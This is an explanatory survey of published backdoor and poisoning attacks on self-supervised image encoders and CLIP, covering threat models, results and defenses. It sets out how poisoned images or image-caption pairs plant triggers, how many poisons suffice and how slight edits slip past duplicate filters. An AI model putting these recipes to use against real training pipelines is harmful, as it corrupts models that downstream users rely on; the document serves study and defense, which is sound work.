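# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning: the published attacks and what each assumes about the attacker

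## Self-supervised pretraining, backdoors and what an attacker may assume

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabeled data, using a task derived from the data itself, such as recognizing that two altered copies come from the same photograph or matching a photograph with its caption. A backdoor attack makes a model give the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, while the model performs normally on other inputs. Researchers described such attacks on image classifiers in 2017 and extended them to self-supervised models from 2021 on. The published attacks vary widely in what they assume the attacker controls, from the finished model down to a few images in an uncurated training set.

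### From unlabeled images to a classifier

Self-supervised pretraining starts with collecting images, usually from the web and usually without looking at them. Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, trained a model named SEER on one billion public Instagram images without filtering them or removing duplicates. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that checking a collection of that size by hand would cost about as much as labeling it, which is the cost that training without labels was meant to avoid.

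Training on the collection produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's representation (many papers say "embedding" or "features"). With ResNet-50, a common image network, the list has 2,048 entries. Someone, often a different party who downloaded the encoder, then builds a downstream classifier on top of it. They gather a much smaller labeled set, run it through the encoder and fit a classifier to the resulting representations. In the simplest version, the encoder stays frozen and the classifier is linear, which means it computes one weighted sum of the representation for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. In the other common version, fine-tuning, the encoder's weights change too.

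*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reports 76.5% accuracy for the linear version on ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start.

### Contrastive learning on one image

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations, and usually to push the representations of other images away. For example, if a batch of $N$ images in SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, includes a photograph of a dog, training pulls the representations of its two altered copies together and pushes them away from those of the other images in the batch.

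1. Make two copies and alter each at random: crop a region and resize it, shift the colors, blur. One copy may show the dog's head in greenish light, the other its flank and some gray grass. These random changes are the augmentations.
2. Pass each copy through the encoder $f$ to get its representation, and then through a small extra network $g$, the projection head, to get a shorter list of numbers $z$. After training, the developer throws $g$ away and keeps $f$.
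3. Do the same with the other images in the batch. There are now $2N$ copies. For the first dog copy, the second dog copy is the positive example and the remaining $2(N-1)$ copies are negative examples.
4. Compute the loss below for every such pair, and adjust the weights of $f$ and $g$ to lower it.

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

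Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ belong to the two dog copies, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller value exaggerates differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over all $2N$ copies except copy $i$ itself, so it includes the positive and every negative. The fraction therefore lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the model picks the right partner from the batch.

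For example, suppose the batch has two images, so that each copy has one positive and two negatives, and set $\tau = 0.5$. If the dog copies have similarity 0.9 and each negative has similarity 0.1, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is one third and the loss 1.10. Real batches are far larger, and with 8,192 images each copy has 16,382 negatives.

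Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named the general form of this loss InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their version allows any positive scoring function where SimCLR uses the exponential of a similarity. They also showed that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things compared, which is how much one reveals about the other. Readers long took this as the reason the method works. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. When they corrected the estimate, the learned representations did no better on downstream tasks, which counts against the older explanation.

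Any feature that both copies of an image share, and that most other images lack, lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with what the image shows. Chen and colleagues found that two crops of one photograph tend to have similar color histograms, and that the histogram alone is enough to tell images apart. A network trained with cropping alone can therefore match copies without learning much about objects, so SimCLR also distorts the colors. This property matters to an attacker because a trigger that survives the augmentations is also a shared feature.

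### Learning without negatives, from clusters and from captions

Negative examples prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same representation. Such an encoder would score perfectly if training only pulled copies of an image together. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which uses two networks instead of negatives. The online network receives one copy of the image and is trained to predict the target network's output for the other copy, using an extra component called the predictor. The loss is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the prediction and the target network's output. Its gradient updates only the online network. The target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. Early in training, each step sets every target weight to 99.6% of its old value plus 0.4% of the corresponding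 online weight.

That loss does not rule out collapse, but Grill and colleagues did not observe it. They hypothesize that the predictor and the slow average together make the collapsed solutions unstable. BYOL grew out of an experiment in which a network trained to predict the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 1.4% for the random network itself. A network can thus learn a better representation than the one it is trained to predict, and BYOL repeats this process continuously. Grill and colleagues distinguish BYOL from contrastive methods because it has no negatives. The literature on attacks tends to group them together because both train a network to produce similar representations for two copies of an image, and "contrastive learning" here includes BYOL.

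Clustering-based pretraining compares groups of images instead of individual images. *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations* (Tendle and Hasan, 2021) divides the family mainly into instance-based methods, which learn to tell single images apart, and clustering-based methods, which learn something closer to classes by using groups found in the data in place of labels. The clearest example of clustering is DeepCluster, from *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018). Once per pass over the data, it computes the features of all images and sorts them into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centers. The network then trains on the group numbers as pseudo-labels, just as a supervised classifier would, until the next regrouping.

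DeepCluster can start from a random network because even an untrained network carries some signal. A classifier on top of one scores about 12% on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. DeepCluster has its own forms of collapse, for example when nearly all the images end up in a few groups. To counter this, it splits a randomly chosen group in two whenever another becomes empty, and samples training images evenly across groups. The best number of groups for ImageNet was 10,000, ten times the number of real classes, so one class can be spread over many groups.

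SwAV does the grouping on the fly. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, keep a set of trainable vectors, the prototypes, and compute for each altered copy a code that records how strongly it belongs to each prototype. The network must then predict the code of one copy from the features of the other, and the reverse:

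$$L(z_t, z_s) = \ell(z_t, q_s) + \ell(z_s, q_t)$$

where $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the features of the two copies, $q_t$ and $q_s$ are their codes, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between a code and the prediction, a measure of how far apart they are. The codes must spread each batch equally over the prototypes, which prevents the solution in which every image gets the same code. SEER used SwAV for its billion images.

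CLIP replaces the second copy of the image with a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder map their inputs into one shared space. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers the similarity of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. CLIP uses the same kind of loss as SimCLR, with a batch size of 32,768. Researchers differ on whether this counts as self-supervised; Radford and colleagues note that earlier papers on learning from captions had called it unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

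CLIP also lets a user build a classifier without any labeled images. The user can type "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", run both through the text encoder and assign an image to the text whose embedding is closer to the image's. This is called a zero-shot classifier.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set out the basic idea with a classifier that read street signs accurately but mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a different sign. The attacker needs the model to do well on any clean test data the user holds back, or the user will reject it, and to go wrong whenever the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues also tried a case close to the later attacks on encoders. They retrained a backdoored network for U.S. signs to recognize Swedish ones, and its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

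An attacker can put a backdoor into a model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes or adds training data, and the victim trains the model. In a model editing attack, the attacker trains or alters the encoder and then distributes it.

Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with targeted poisoning, another form of data poisoning. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) defines targeted poisoning as an attack that makes the model misclassify one particular test image chosen by the attacker. The attacker must know that exact image in advance, but uses no trigger and does not need to alter the image at test time. A backdoor works on any image, but the attacker must be able to add the trigger to it at test time.

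### Labels, and what an attacker does without them

Most of the early work attacked supervised classifiers, where every training image comes with a label. In the standard method, called a dirty-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on a few images of anything and labels them all as the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The trigger is then the only feature that predicts these labels, and the model learns it readily. One weakness of the attack is that it assumes access to the labeling process, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes. Another is that the false labels stand out. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) mixed 100 poisoned images into a set of 50,000 and ranked the whole set by how badly each label fitted the predictions of a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. About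 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label. Turner and colleagues found that simply stamping the trigger on images from the target class fails. Even with 25% poisoning, only one class passed a 50% success rate. The model can already classify a picture of a bird by the bird, so it has little need to rely on the trigger. They therefore distorted the images slightly, making the bird hard for a model to recognize while still looking like a bird to a person. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poison and succeed less often, but *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that works with poisons amounting to 0.05% of the training set.

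Self-supervised pretraining uses no class labels, so the attacker cannot directly train the model to classify a triggered image as a bird. The attacker can only influence the representations of triggered images, and must rely on a classifier that someone else later trains on clean labeled data to map those representations to "bird". Carlini and Terzis make the same point about CLIP, even though captions give their attacker something close to a label. Training can lower the loss on a false image-caption pair by moving either the image's representation or the caption's, and only moving the image's helps the attacker.

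The lack of labels also removes an obstacle for the attacker. In supervised training, the classifier learns to predict the label from the bird rather than from the trigger. Contrastive pretraining instead teaches the encoder to match two copies of an image, and a patch that looks the same in both makes them easy to match. Saha and colleagues suggest that this is why stamping the trigger on target-class images, which failed on supervised classifiers, can work on encoders.

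### The questions a threat model answers

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Threat models for attacks on self-supervised learning differ on five questions.

- What does the attacker control? At one extreme, the trainer in BadNets may alter the data, the training settings or the weights themselves. At the other, the attacker that Saha and colleagues describe posts images on the web and waits for a scraper to pick them up.
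- What does the attacker know of the target class? Some attacks need many target-class samples, images that the attacker knows to belong to that class, inside the training data. Others need only a few reference images, which are target-class samples collected elsewhere. An attacker with nothing but an unlabeled pile may have neither.
- Does the attacker choose the target beforehand? The alternatives are to plant a trigger and find out later which class it leads to, or to settle for any wrong answer, which is an untargeted attack.
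- How much does the attacker poison?
- What does the attacker know of the victim's training? Turner and colleagues mostly assume full knowledge of the network and the procedure, and Saha and colleagues assume none. The downstream stage needs its own answer: Carlini and Terzis give their attacker no access to the data or the algorithm used there.

An attack can assume little about the attacker in one respect and a lot in another. Saha and colleagues' attacker needs no information about the training, but in the main experiment has about 650 images of the target class, which is a lot to require. Calling an attacker "weak" therefore means little without saying in which respect. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) sorts attacks by stage, trigger type, domain and objective, but none of these covers knowledge of the target class, where several of the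 image attacks differ most.

### How researchers measure success

Two kinds of number matter, because the attacker has two aims. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the downstream classifier gets right, and a stealthy attack leaves it about where it would be with a clean encoder. *BadEncoder* (2021) reports the two figures side by side, as clean accuracy and backdoored accuracy. The attack success rate measures the other aim. In the definition of Turner and colleagues it is

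$$\Pr\left[F(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $x$ is a test image, $y$ its true class, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger and $F$ the complete classifier, here the encoder with the downstream classifier on top. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class already, since a working classifier would assign them there anyway.

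Saha and colleagues instead report the number of false positives, which are triggered images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Their usual test set, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has 50 validation images per class, so 4,950 images can become false positives. A count of 1,000 therefore corresponds to a success rate of about 20%. They also test a clean model on the triggered images as a control, because the patch hides part of the picture. With MoCo v2, a contrastive method, the patch alone lowered a clean model's accuracy from 49.9% to 47.0%.

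Targeted poisoning aims to have only one image misclassified, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the success rate as the share that got it wrong. A 40% success rate here means that the attack worked in 40% of training runs, not that it affected 40% of images.

The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, but papers do not always state it that way. The attack in *Narcissus* poisoned 0.5% of the target class, which is 0.05% of the training set. Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the whole training set, which took half of the images in the target class. On full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, poisoning every image of one class gives a rate of only 0.1%. The size of the dataset matters just as much, because a low rate on a large dataset can still mean a lot of work. Carlini and Terzis estimate that at the rates of earlier supervised attacks,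 an attacker on CLIP would have to modify a million images.

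## Poisoning images of one class: Saha and colleagues (2021)

In the simplest published attack, the attacker pastes the same small patch onto photographs of one class, posts them online and waits for somebody to collect them for training. This requires no access to a model and no computation beyond the pasting. Saha and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study backdoors in self-supervised learning, tested the attack on six pretraining methods. Researchers who propose newer attacks usually compare their results with this one's.

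### The attacker and the four steps

The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, such as Rottweilers. The attack works only if a scraper collects the poisoned images, someone trains an encoder on them, and someone builds a downstream classifier with "Rottweiler" among its classes. The attacker controls none of these steps, doesn't know the network or the training method, and assigns no labels. The attacker does need a supply of images known to show Rottweilers and a way to put the trigger into the finished classifier's input.

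1. The attacker pastes the trigger at a random place on each of these Rottweiler photographs and gets them into the unlabeled training set.
2. The victim pretrains an encoder on that set with an ordinary self-supervised method.
3. The victim, or someone who downloaded the encoder, trains a linear classifier on top of it with clean labeled images.
4. The classifier works normally on ordinary test images. When the attacker pastes the trigger onto a photograph of a laptop, the classifier labels it a Rottweiler.

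Saha and colleagues took their ten triggers from earlier work on supervised classifiers. Each trigger is a blurry square made by enlarging a 4×4 grid of random colors. In the main experiment, it measures 50×50 pixels and covers about 5% of the image.

### Why the patch ends up with the class

Rottweilers vary in pose, lighting and background, while the patch looks almost the same every time, so an encoder trained to match two copies of an image easily learns to detect the patch. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers in the poisoned training set, the encoder also comes to associate it with their features. Saha and colleagues attribute the attack's success to this co-occurrence. The downstream classifier is trained without the patch, but the encoder gives a triggered laptop a representation close to those of Rottweilers, so the classifier labels it a Rottweiler. When Saha and colleagues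 plotted representations in two dimensions, triggered images from many classes lay next to the target class for the backdoored encoder but were scattered evenly for a clean one.

In the first version of the paper, they instead attributed the attack's success to random cropping. They argued that if one cropped copy of a poisoned photograph includes the patch and the other misses it, training pulls the two representations together, so the encoder learns to associate the patch with the dog.

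For the final version, Saha and colleagues tested the cropping explanation on MoCo v2. They made one copy of each poisoned image from the triggered photograph and the other from the clean original, so the patch could never appear in both. If the explanation were right, the attack should still have worked. Instead, false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for an encoder trained on clean data. In case the encoder had failed to learn what the patch looks like, they then also put the patch on both copies of random images from all classes, which gave 47 false positives. The attack seems to need the patch in both copies of the same target-class image.

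The altered training rewards the encoder for matching the copies, which may explain the result. The triggered copy usually still shows the dog, so the encoder can match the copies by the dog, and the patch only makes matching harder. Some later attacks do exploit pairs of crops in which only one contains the trigger, but they arrange the image so that this crop leaves out the target object.

### Results on ImageNet-100

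The main experiment used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images. Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 images, half of one class and 0.5% of the whole set. They repeated this for ten target classes, each with its own trigger. They trained the linear classifier on 1% of the labeled images, none of them poisoned.

Saha and colleagues attacked four methods besides MoCo v2 and BYOL. MSF (mean shift) pulls an image's representation toward those of its nearest neighbors in the dataset. Jigsaw trains a network to predict the order of shuffled image pieces, and RotNet trains one to predict the angle by which an image has been rotated. A masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs an image from only a quarter of it. MAE did poorly with a linear classifier trained on so few labels, so they fine-tuned the whole network instead.

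The table gives averages over the ten target classes. Success rates are out of the 4,950 validation images from other classes.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images, clean → backdoored encoder | False positives on triggered images, clean encoder | False positives on triggered images, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% → 50.1% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 60.0% → 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
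| MSF | 59.0% → 60.1% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% → 20.2% | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20.3% → 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| MAE | 64.2% → 64.6% | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

The victim cannot detect the attack from accuracy on clean images. But even with BYOL, the trigger fails on about seven images in ten. When the victim used 10% of the clean labels downstream instead of 1%, the success rate rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 38% for BYOL and 30% for MSF.

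The attack's success varied widely across target classes. Its success rate against BYOL ranged from 5.8% for vacuum cleaners to 74% for gas masks. With MSF, 2,520 triggered images were classified as "ambulance" but only 14 as "Rottweiler", one fewer than with a clean encoder. The Rottweiler trigger still reduced accuracy on triggered images to 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean encoder, but the additional errors went to classes other than the attacker's target. Because each target class had its own trigger, these runs cannot show whether the differences in success came from the class or the trigger.

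### Does the pretraining method protect the encoder?

The attack worked on the three methods that pull representations together and mostly failed on the other three. Saha and colleagues take this as support for their view that the similarity objective creates the weakness. For Jigsaw and RotNet the evidence is weak, because those encoders perform poorly in general. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tracked a poisoned BYOL encoder during training. It produced 73 false positives for the Rottweiler class at 27% clean accuracy, not far from the Jigsaw and RotNet figures, and 3,145 at 53%. Perhaps an encoder has to represent Rottweilers reasonably well before a trigger can become associated with them.

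The masked autoencoder is a better test because it is accurate. But it also used a transformer called ViT-B, while the other encoders used ResNet-18, and its whole network was fine-tuned. Tejankar and colleagues attacked the same transformer trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and got 1,709 false positives with a linear classifier and 686 after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned masked autoencoder on that transformer gave 98, averaged over four target classes. Fine-tuning therefore removed more than half of the false positives with MoCo v3, but fine-tuning and the network don't account for the whole difference between the encoders. The training task is the most likely reason for the rest, as the original explanation predicts.

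### How well the attack holds up elsewhere

Other groups have measured different success rates. Tejankar and colleagues, whose group includes two members of the original team, reran the attack on the same ten pairs of class and trigger and got 14.2% for MoCo v2 and 42.0% for BYOL, both higher than the original results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, measured 5.5% for MoCo v2 on their own 100-class subset of ImageNet.

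Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable results for this attack in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, where they ran six poisoning attacks under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, this attack reached between 13% (MoCo v2) and 39% (BYOL), where chance is about 10%. On ImageNet-100 it stayed near chance with every method they tried. Yet Tejankar and colleagues got 62% on CIFAR-10 with BYOL, at half the poisoning rate and with a different target class. The original results vary a lot from class to class, so the choice of target may explain part of the disagreement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because even the worst of the ten original BYOL runs on ImageNet-100 was clearly above chance.

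Several groups blame the attack's weaknesses on the design of the poisoned images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) suggests that augmentations easily distort a randomly placed patch, which makes many of the poisoned images ineffective. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) call the co-occurrence of trigger and target object "fragile". Later attackers have mostly tried to strengthen this co-occurrence.

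### How many images the attacker needs

With MoCo v2, Saha and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.05% to 1%. At 1%, where every image of the target class carried the trigger, there were 1,683 false positives, a success rate of 34%. Halving the number of poisoned images cut the false positives by almost three quarters, to 461. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoored encoder was barely distinguishable from a clean one.

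In the main experiment of the paper's first version, Saha and colleagues poisoned the whole class and trained the classifier on all the labels, which made the attack look much stronger. MoCo v2 averaged 2,383 false positives over five target classes, or 48%. The paper gives an average of 2,463 for BYOL, but the five BYOL results it lists average 3,292, or 67%.

Saha and colleagues argue that a few hundred poisoned images could be enough on a larger dataset, where they would make up a tiny share. Their run on the full ImageNet gives only weak support for this. They put the trigger on every Rottweiler image, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and false positives for "Rottweiler" rose from 52 to 1,013. They count this as a success, but the validation set has 49,950 images outside the target class, so the success rate is about 2%.

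The count understates the attack's effect, because the model assigned many triggered images to neighboring classes. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds, including Doberman and Rottweiler, so the attack worked better than the 2% suggests for an attacker who only wanted images classified as some kind of dog.

Saha and colleagues then deliberately targeted such a group. They poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from tabby to jaguar, again 0.1% of the data. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538. This attacker alters a much smaller share of any one class but cannot control which cat the classifier picks.

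In these experiments the attacker alters images already in the dataset, but a real attacker who posts photographs online can only add to it. Tejankar and colleagues came closer to that situation by adding 700 photographs of one dish, all carrying the trigger, to ImageNet-100. The photographs came from Food-101, a collection of food pictures. After pretraining with BYOL, they built a classifier for the 101 dishes. On average over four target dishes, it classified 3,127 of the 5,000 test images of other dishes (63%) as the target.

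That is far above the usual BYOL figure, though the attacker used only slightly more images than in the main experiment. A plausible reason is that the pretraining data contained no clean pictures of the dish, so every picture of it used to train the encoder included the patch. For a class that is common online, an attacker would have to compete with the clean photographs of it.

### An attacker who knows nothing about the classes

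In one experiment, the attacker does not need to recognize images of a target class. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on about 6,500 randomly chosen ImageNet-100 training images, 5% of the total. This attack cannot target a particular class, so they measured how much the trigger lowers accuracy. They ran the experiment on MoCo v2 with five different triggers.

On triggered images, the clean encoder averaged 46.6% accuracy and the backdoored one 41.7%, a difference of about 5 points. On clean images, the backdoored encoder was about 1 point less accurate than the clean one. The first version of the paper reports the same results as a drop of more than 7 points in one place and 9 in another. Those figures are differences between accuracy on clean and triggered images, so they include the accuracy that even a clean encoder loses when the patch is added.

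Even this effect comes mostly from one trigger, which lowered accuracy by 16 points. Another had no effect, and the four weaker triggers lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average.

Saha and colleagues explain that a patch scattered over all classes never becomes strongly associated with any of them. The targeted runs support this. With MoCo v2, 650 poisons in one class lowered accuracy on triggered images by 4.5 points, almost as much as ten times that number spread at random. About 1,300 in one class lowered it by 15 points. An attacker who has only unlabeled images can therefore do some harm by spreading poisons at random, but needs many more of them and can't choose which wrong class the model predicts.

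### Distillation as a defense

As a defense, Saha and colleagues propose training a second encoder, the student, to imitate the backdoored one, the teacher, on images known to be clean. Because the student starts from random weights and these images don't contain the trigger, it has little opportunity to learn how the teacher responds to the trigger.

Saha and colleagues used an existing method called CompRess. For each clean image, it measures how similar the teacher's representation of that image is to its representations of randomly chosen other images, called anchors, and turns the similarities into a probability distribution. It does the same for the student and trains the student to match the teacher's distribution. The student learns which images the teacher represents similarly, without needing labels.

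They tested this against the strongest version of the attack on MoCo v2, with all images of the target class poisoned.

| Encoder | Clean images used for distillation | Accuracy on clean images | False positives on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored teacher | none | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Student | 25% of ImageNet-100 | 44.6% | 38 |
| Student | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Student | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

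Distillation almost removes the backdoor in every case, but it also lowers the model's accuracy, and the drop grows steeply as clean images become scarcer. A victim who trusts a quarter of the data could instead pretrain on that quarter alone. The first version of the paper compares the two options, using a classifier trained on more labels. The distilled student reached 61.7% accuracy and the encoder pretrained on the clean quarter reached 57.2%, so using the poisoned encoder as a teacher still gave better accuracy than discarding it.

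Getting the clean images is the larger difficulty. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 images that someone has to verify as clean, and the attack was plausible because nobody inspects such collections. Tejankar and colleagues designed a defense called PatchSearch that needs no trusted images. It groups the training images by their representations, cuts out the patch that most determines an image's group, and pastes it onto other images to see how many change groups. The defender trains a detector on the patches that change the most images' groups, removes the images it flags, and pretrains again. In the same setting as the table, this kept clean accuracy at 49.4%, with 50 false positives.

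PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. It also works badly when the backdoor is weak. With a MoCo v2 encoder at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only about half of the 20 images PatchSearch ranked as most suspicious were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching with a transformer encoder, in which the same poisoned images produce a stronger backdoor, and then pretraining the MoCo v2 encoder on the filtered data.

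## Poisoning image and caption pairs: Carlini and Terzis (2021)

The attacker that Saha and colleagues describe needs hundreds of images of the target class, because only the images link the trigger to that class. In a dataset of image-caption pairs, the attacker can make the link with captions instead, so they need no images of the target class. For example, they can paste the trigger onto a few hundred photographs of other things, such as dogs, and give each one a caption about basketball. A CLIP-style model learns to match images with captions, so it comes to represent anything carrying the trigger as if it showed basketball.

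Carlini and Terzis tested this backdoor in 2021 along with a targeted poisoning attack, which affects a single image and needs no trigger. The backdoor required poisoning 0.01% of the training data, or 300 of 3 million pairs, while the targeted attack required 0.0001%, or three pairs.

### Building the poisoned pairs

An attacker who wants a backdoor that leads to "basketball" proceeds as follows.

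1. Collect captions that contain the word. Carlini and Terzis searched the training dataset itself for them. Some of the captions mislead, such as one about a hoop with no net beside a rural house, but most fit well enough for the attack to work.
2. Take arbitrary images and paste the trigger onto each. Theirs was a 16×16 checkerboard on a 224×224 image, about 0.5% of the area.
3. Pair these images with the captions and get the pairs into the training set.

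The resulting poison set is

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x_i \oplus b,\ c) : c \in C,\ x_i \in X\}$$

where $C$ is the set of captions, $X$ a small set of images, and $x_i \oplus b$ the image $x_i$ with the trigger $b$ on it. For targeted poisoning, the attacker instead pairs one unaltered image $x'$ with every caption, which gives $\{(x', c) : c \in C\}$.

The attack depends on using many different captions, so that training moves the image's representation rather than the captions'. Carlini and Terzis argue that the model can move the image more easily than it can move every caption. Variety also helps against automatic removal of duplicates. Adding slight noise to the image or changing a few words gets past an exact-match filter without weakening the attack.

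In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) measured how such poisons affect the image encoder. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, added a trigger to a copy of each, and compared the representations of the original and the copy. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.8 in a clean CLIP model and about 0.2 in a poisoned one, where the triggered copies formed their own cluster. The zero-shot classifier assigned about 99% of triggered images to the target class, "banana". The backdoor can also affect retrieval systems and larger vision-language models, because developers often build CLIP's encoder into them unchanged, as *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out.

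### Three pairs against one image

Carlini and Terzis used two datasets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. They trained an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. For each targeted attack, they picked an image and one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and added 1 to 512 poisoned pairs.

Poisoning three pairs in Conceptual Captions made the zero-shot classifier assign the target image to the attacker's class in 40% of cases. Poisoning 15 pairs in the larger YFCC dataset, also a rate of one in a million, succeeded in 20% of cases. Carlini's earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones, needed to poison 0.1% of the data.

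Carlini and Terzis also trained linear classifiers on the representations of 50,000 labeled ImageNet images. These classifiers misclassified the chosen image whenever the zero-shot classifier did.

### Three hundred pairs for a backdoor

Testing the backdoor took much more compute, because each trained model can hold only one backdoor. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates (150, 300 and 1,500 pairs), which took about 10,000 GPU hours. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor succeeded 50% of the time on zero-shot classifiers. The poisoned models were not measurably less accurate on clean images.

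A backdoor that worked on a model's zero-shot classifier sometimes failed on linear classifiers for the same model. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. The 50% figure therefore does not carry over to the linear classifiers that Saha and colleagues used to measure their attack.

Later groups repeated the backdoor on Conceptual Captions with the same kind of encoder and got much higher success rates. Bansal and colleagues reached 95.3% with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. One likely reason is that both groups used caption templates such as "a photo of a banana", the same form used for class names in zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis deliberately assumed that their backdoor attacker did not know those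 phrases. Bansal and colleagues also trained for about twice as many passes over the data.

The attack's success also depends on the encoder. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), Huang and colleagues used ten times as many poisons for the patch as with the ResNet-50, and some other triggers mostly failed. WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image, succeeded on 84% of images with the ResNet-50 and 12% with the transformer at the same poisoning rate.

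### Measuring a backdoor without a classifier

Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for further experiments, so Carlini and Terzis devised a measure that varies less from run to run and needed only eight. The backdoor z-score compares the similarity of triggered images to one another with that of ordinary images:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus b), f(v \oplus b)\rangle - \operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{sd}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}$$

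Here $u$ and $v$ are random images, $f$ is the image encoder, the angle brackets denote cosine similarity, and sd is the standard deviation. (Carlini and Terzis print the variance in the denominator, but the scores they report fit the standard deviation.) In a model poisoned at 0.01%, the typical similarity was 0.1 between two ordinary images and 0.78 between two triggered images, about five standard deviations higher.

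The z-score requires no class names or downstream classifier. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity. But the score doesn't measure whether triggered images land in the target class, and they could cluster tightly somewhere else.

They used the z-score to study four features of the attack.

- **Position of the trigger.** With 75 poisons, the trigger had to sit in the same corner every time (a score of 2.5, compared with almost zero for random positions). Above 300, random positions worked far better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image.
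- **Size of the trigger.** A 2×2 patch failed and a 4×4 patch worked. Patches larger than 16×16 brought no clear gain.
- **Size of the model.** A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.
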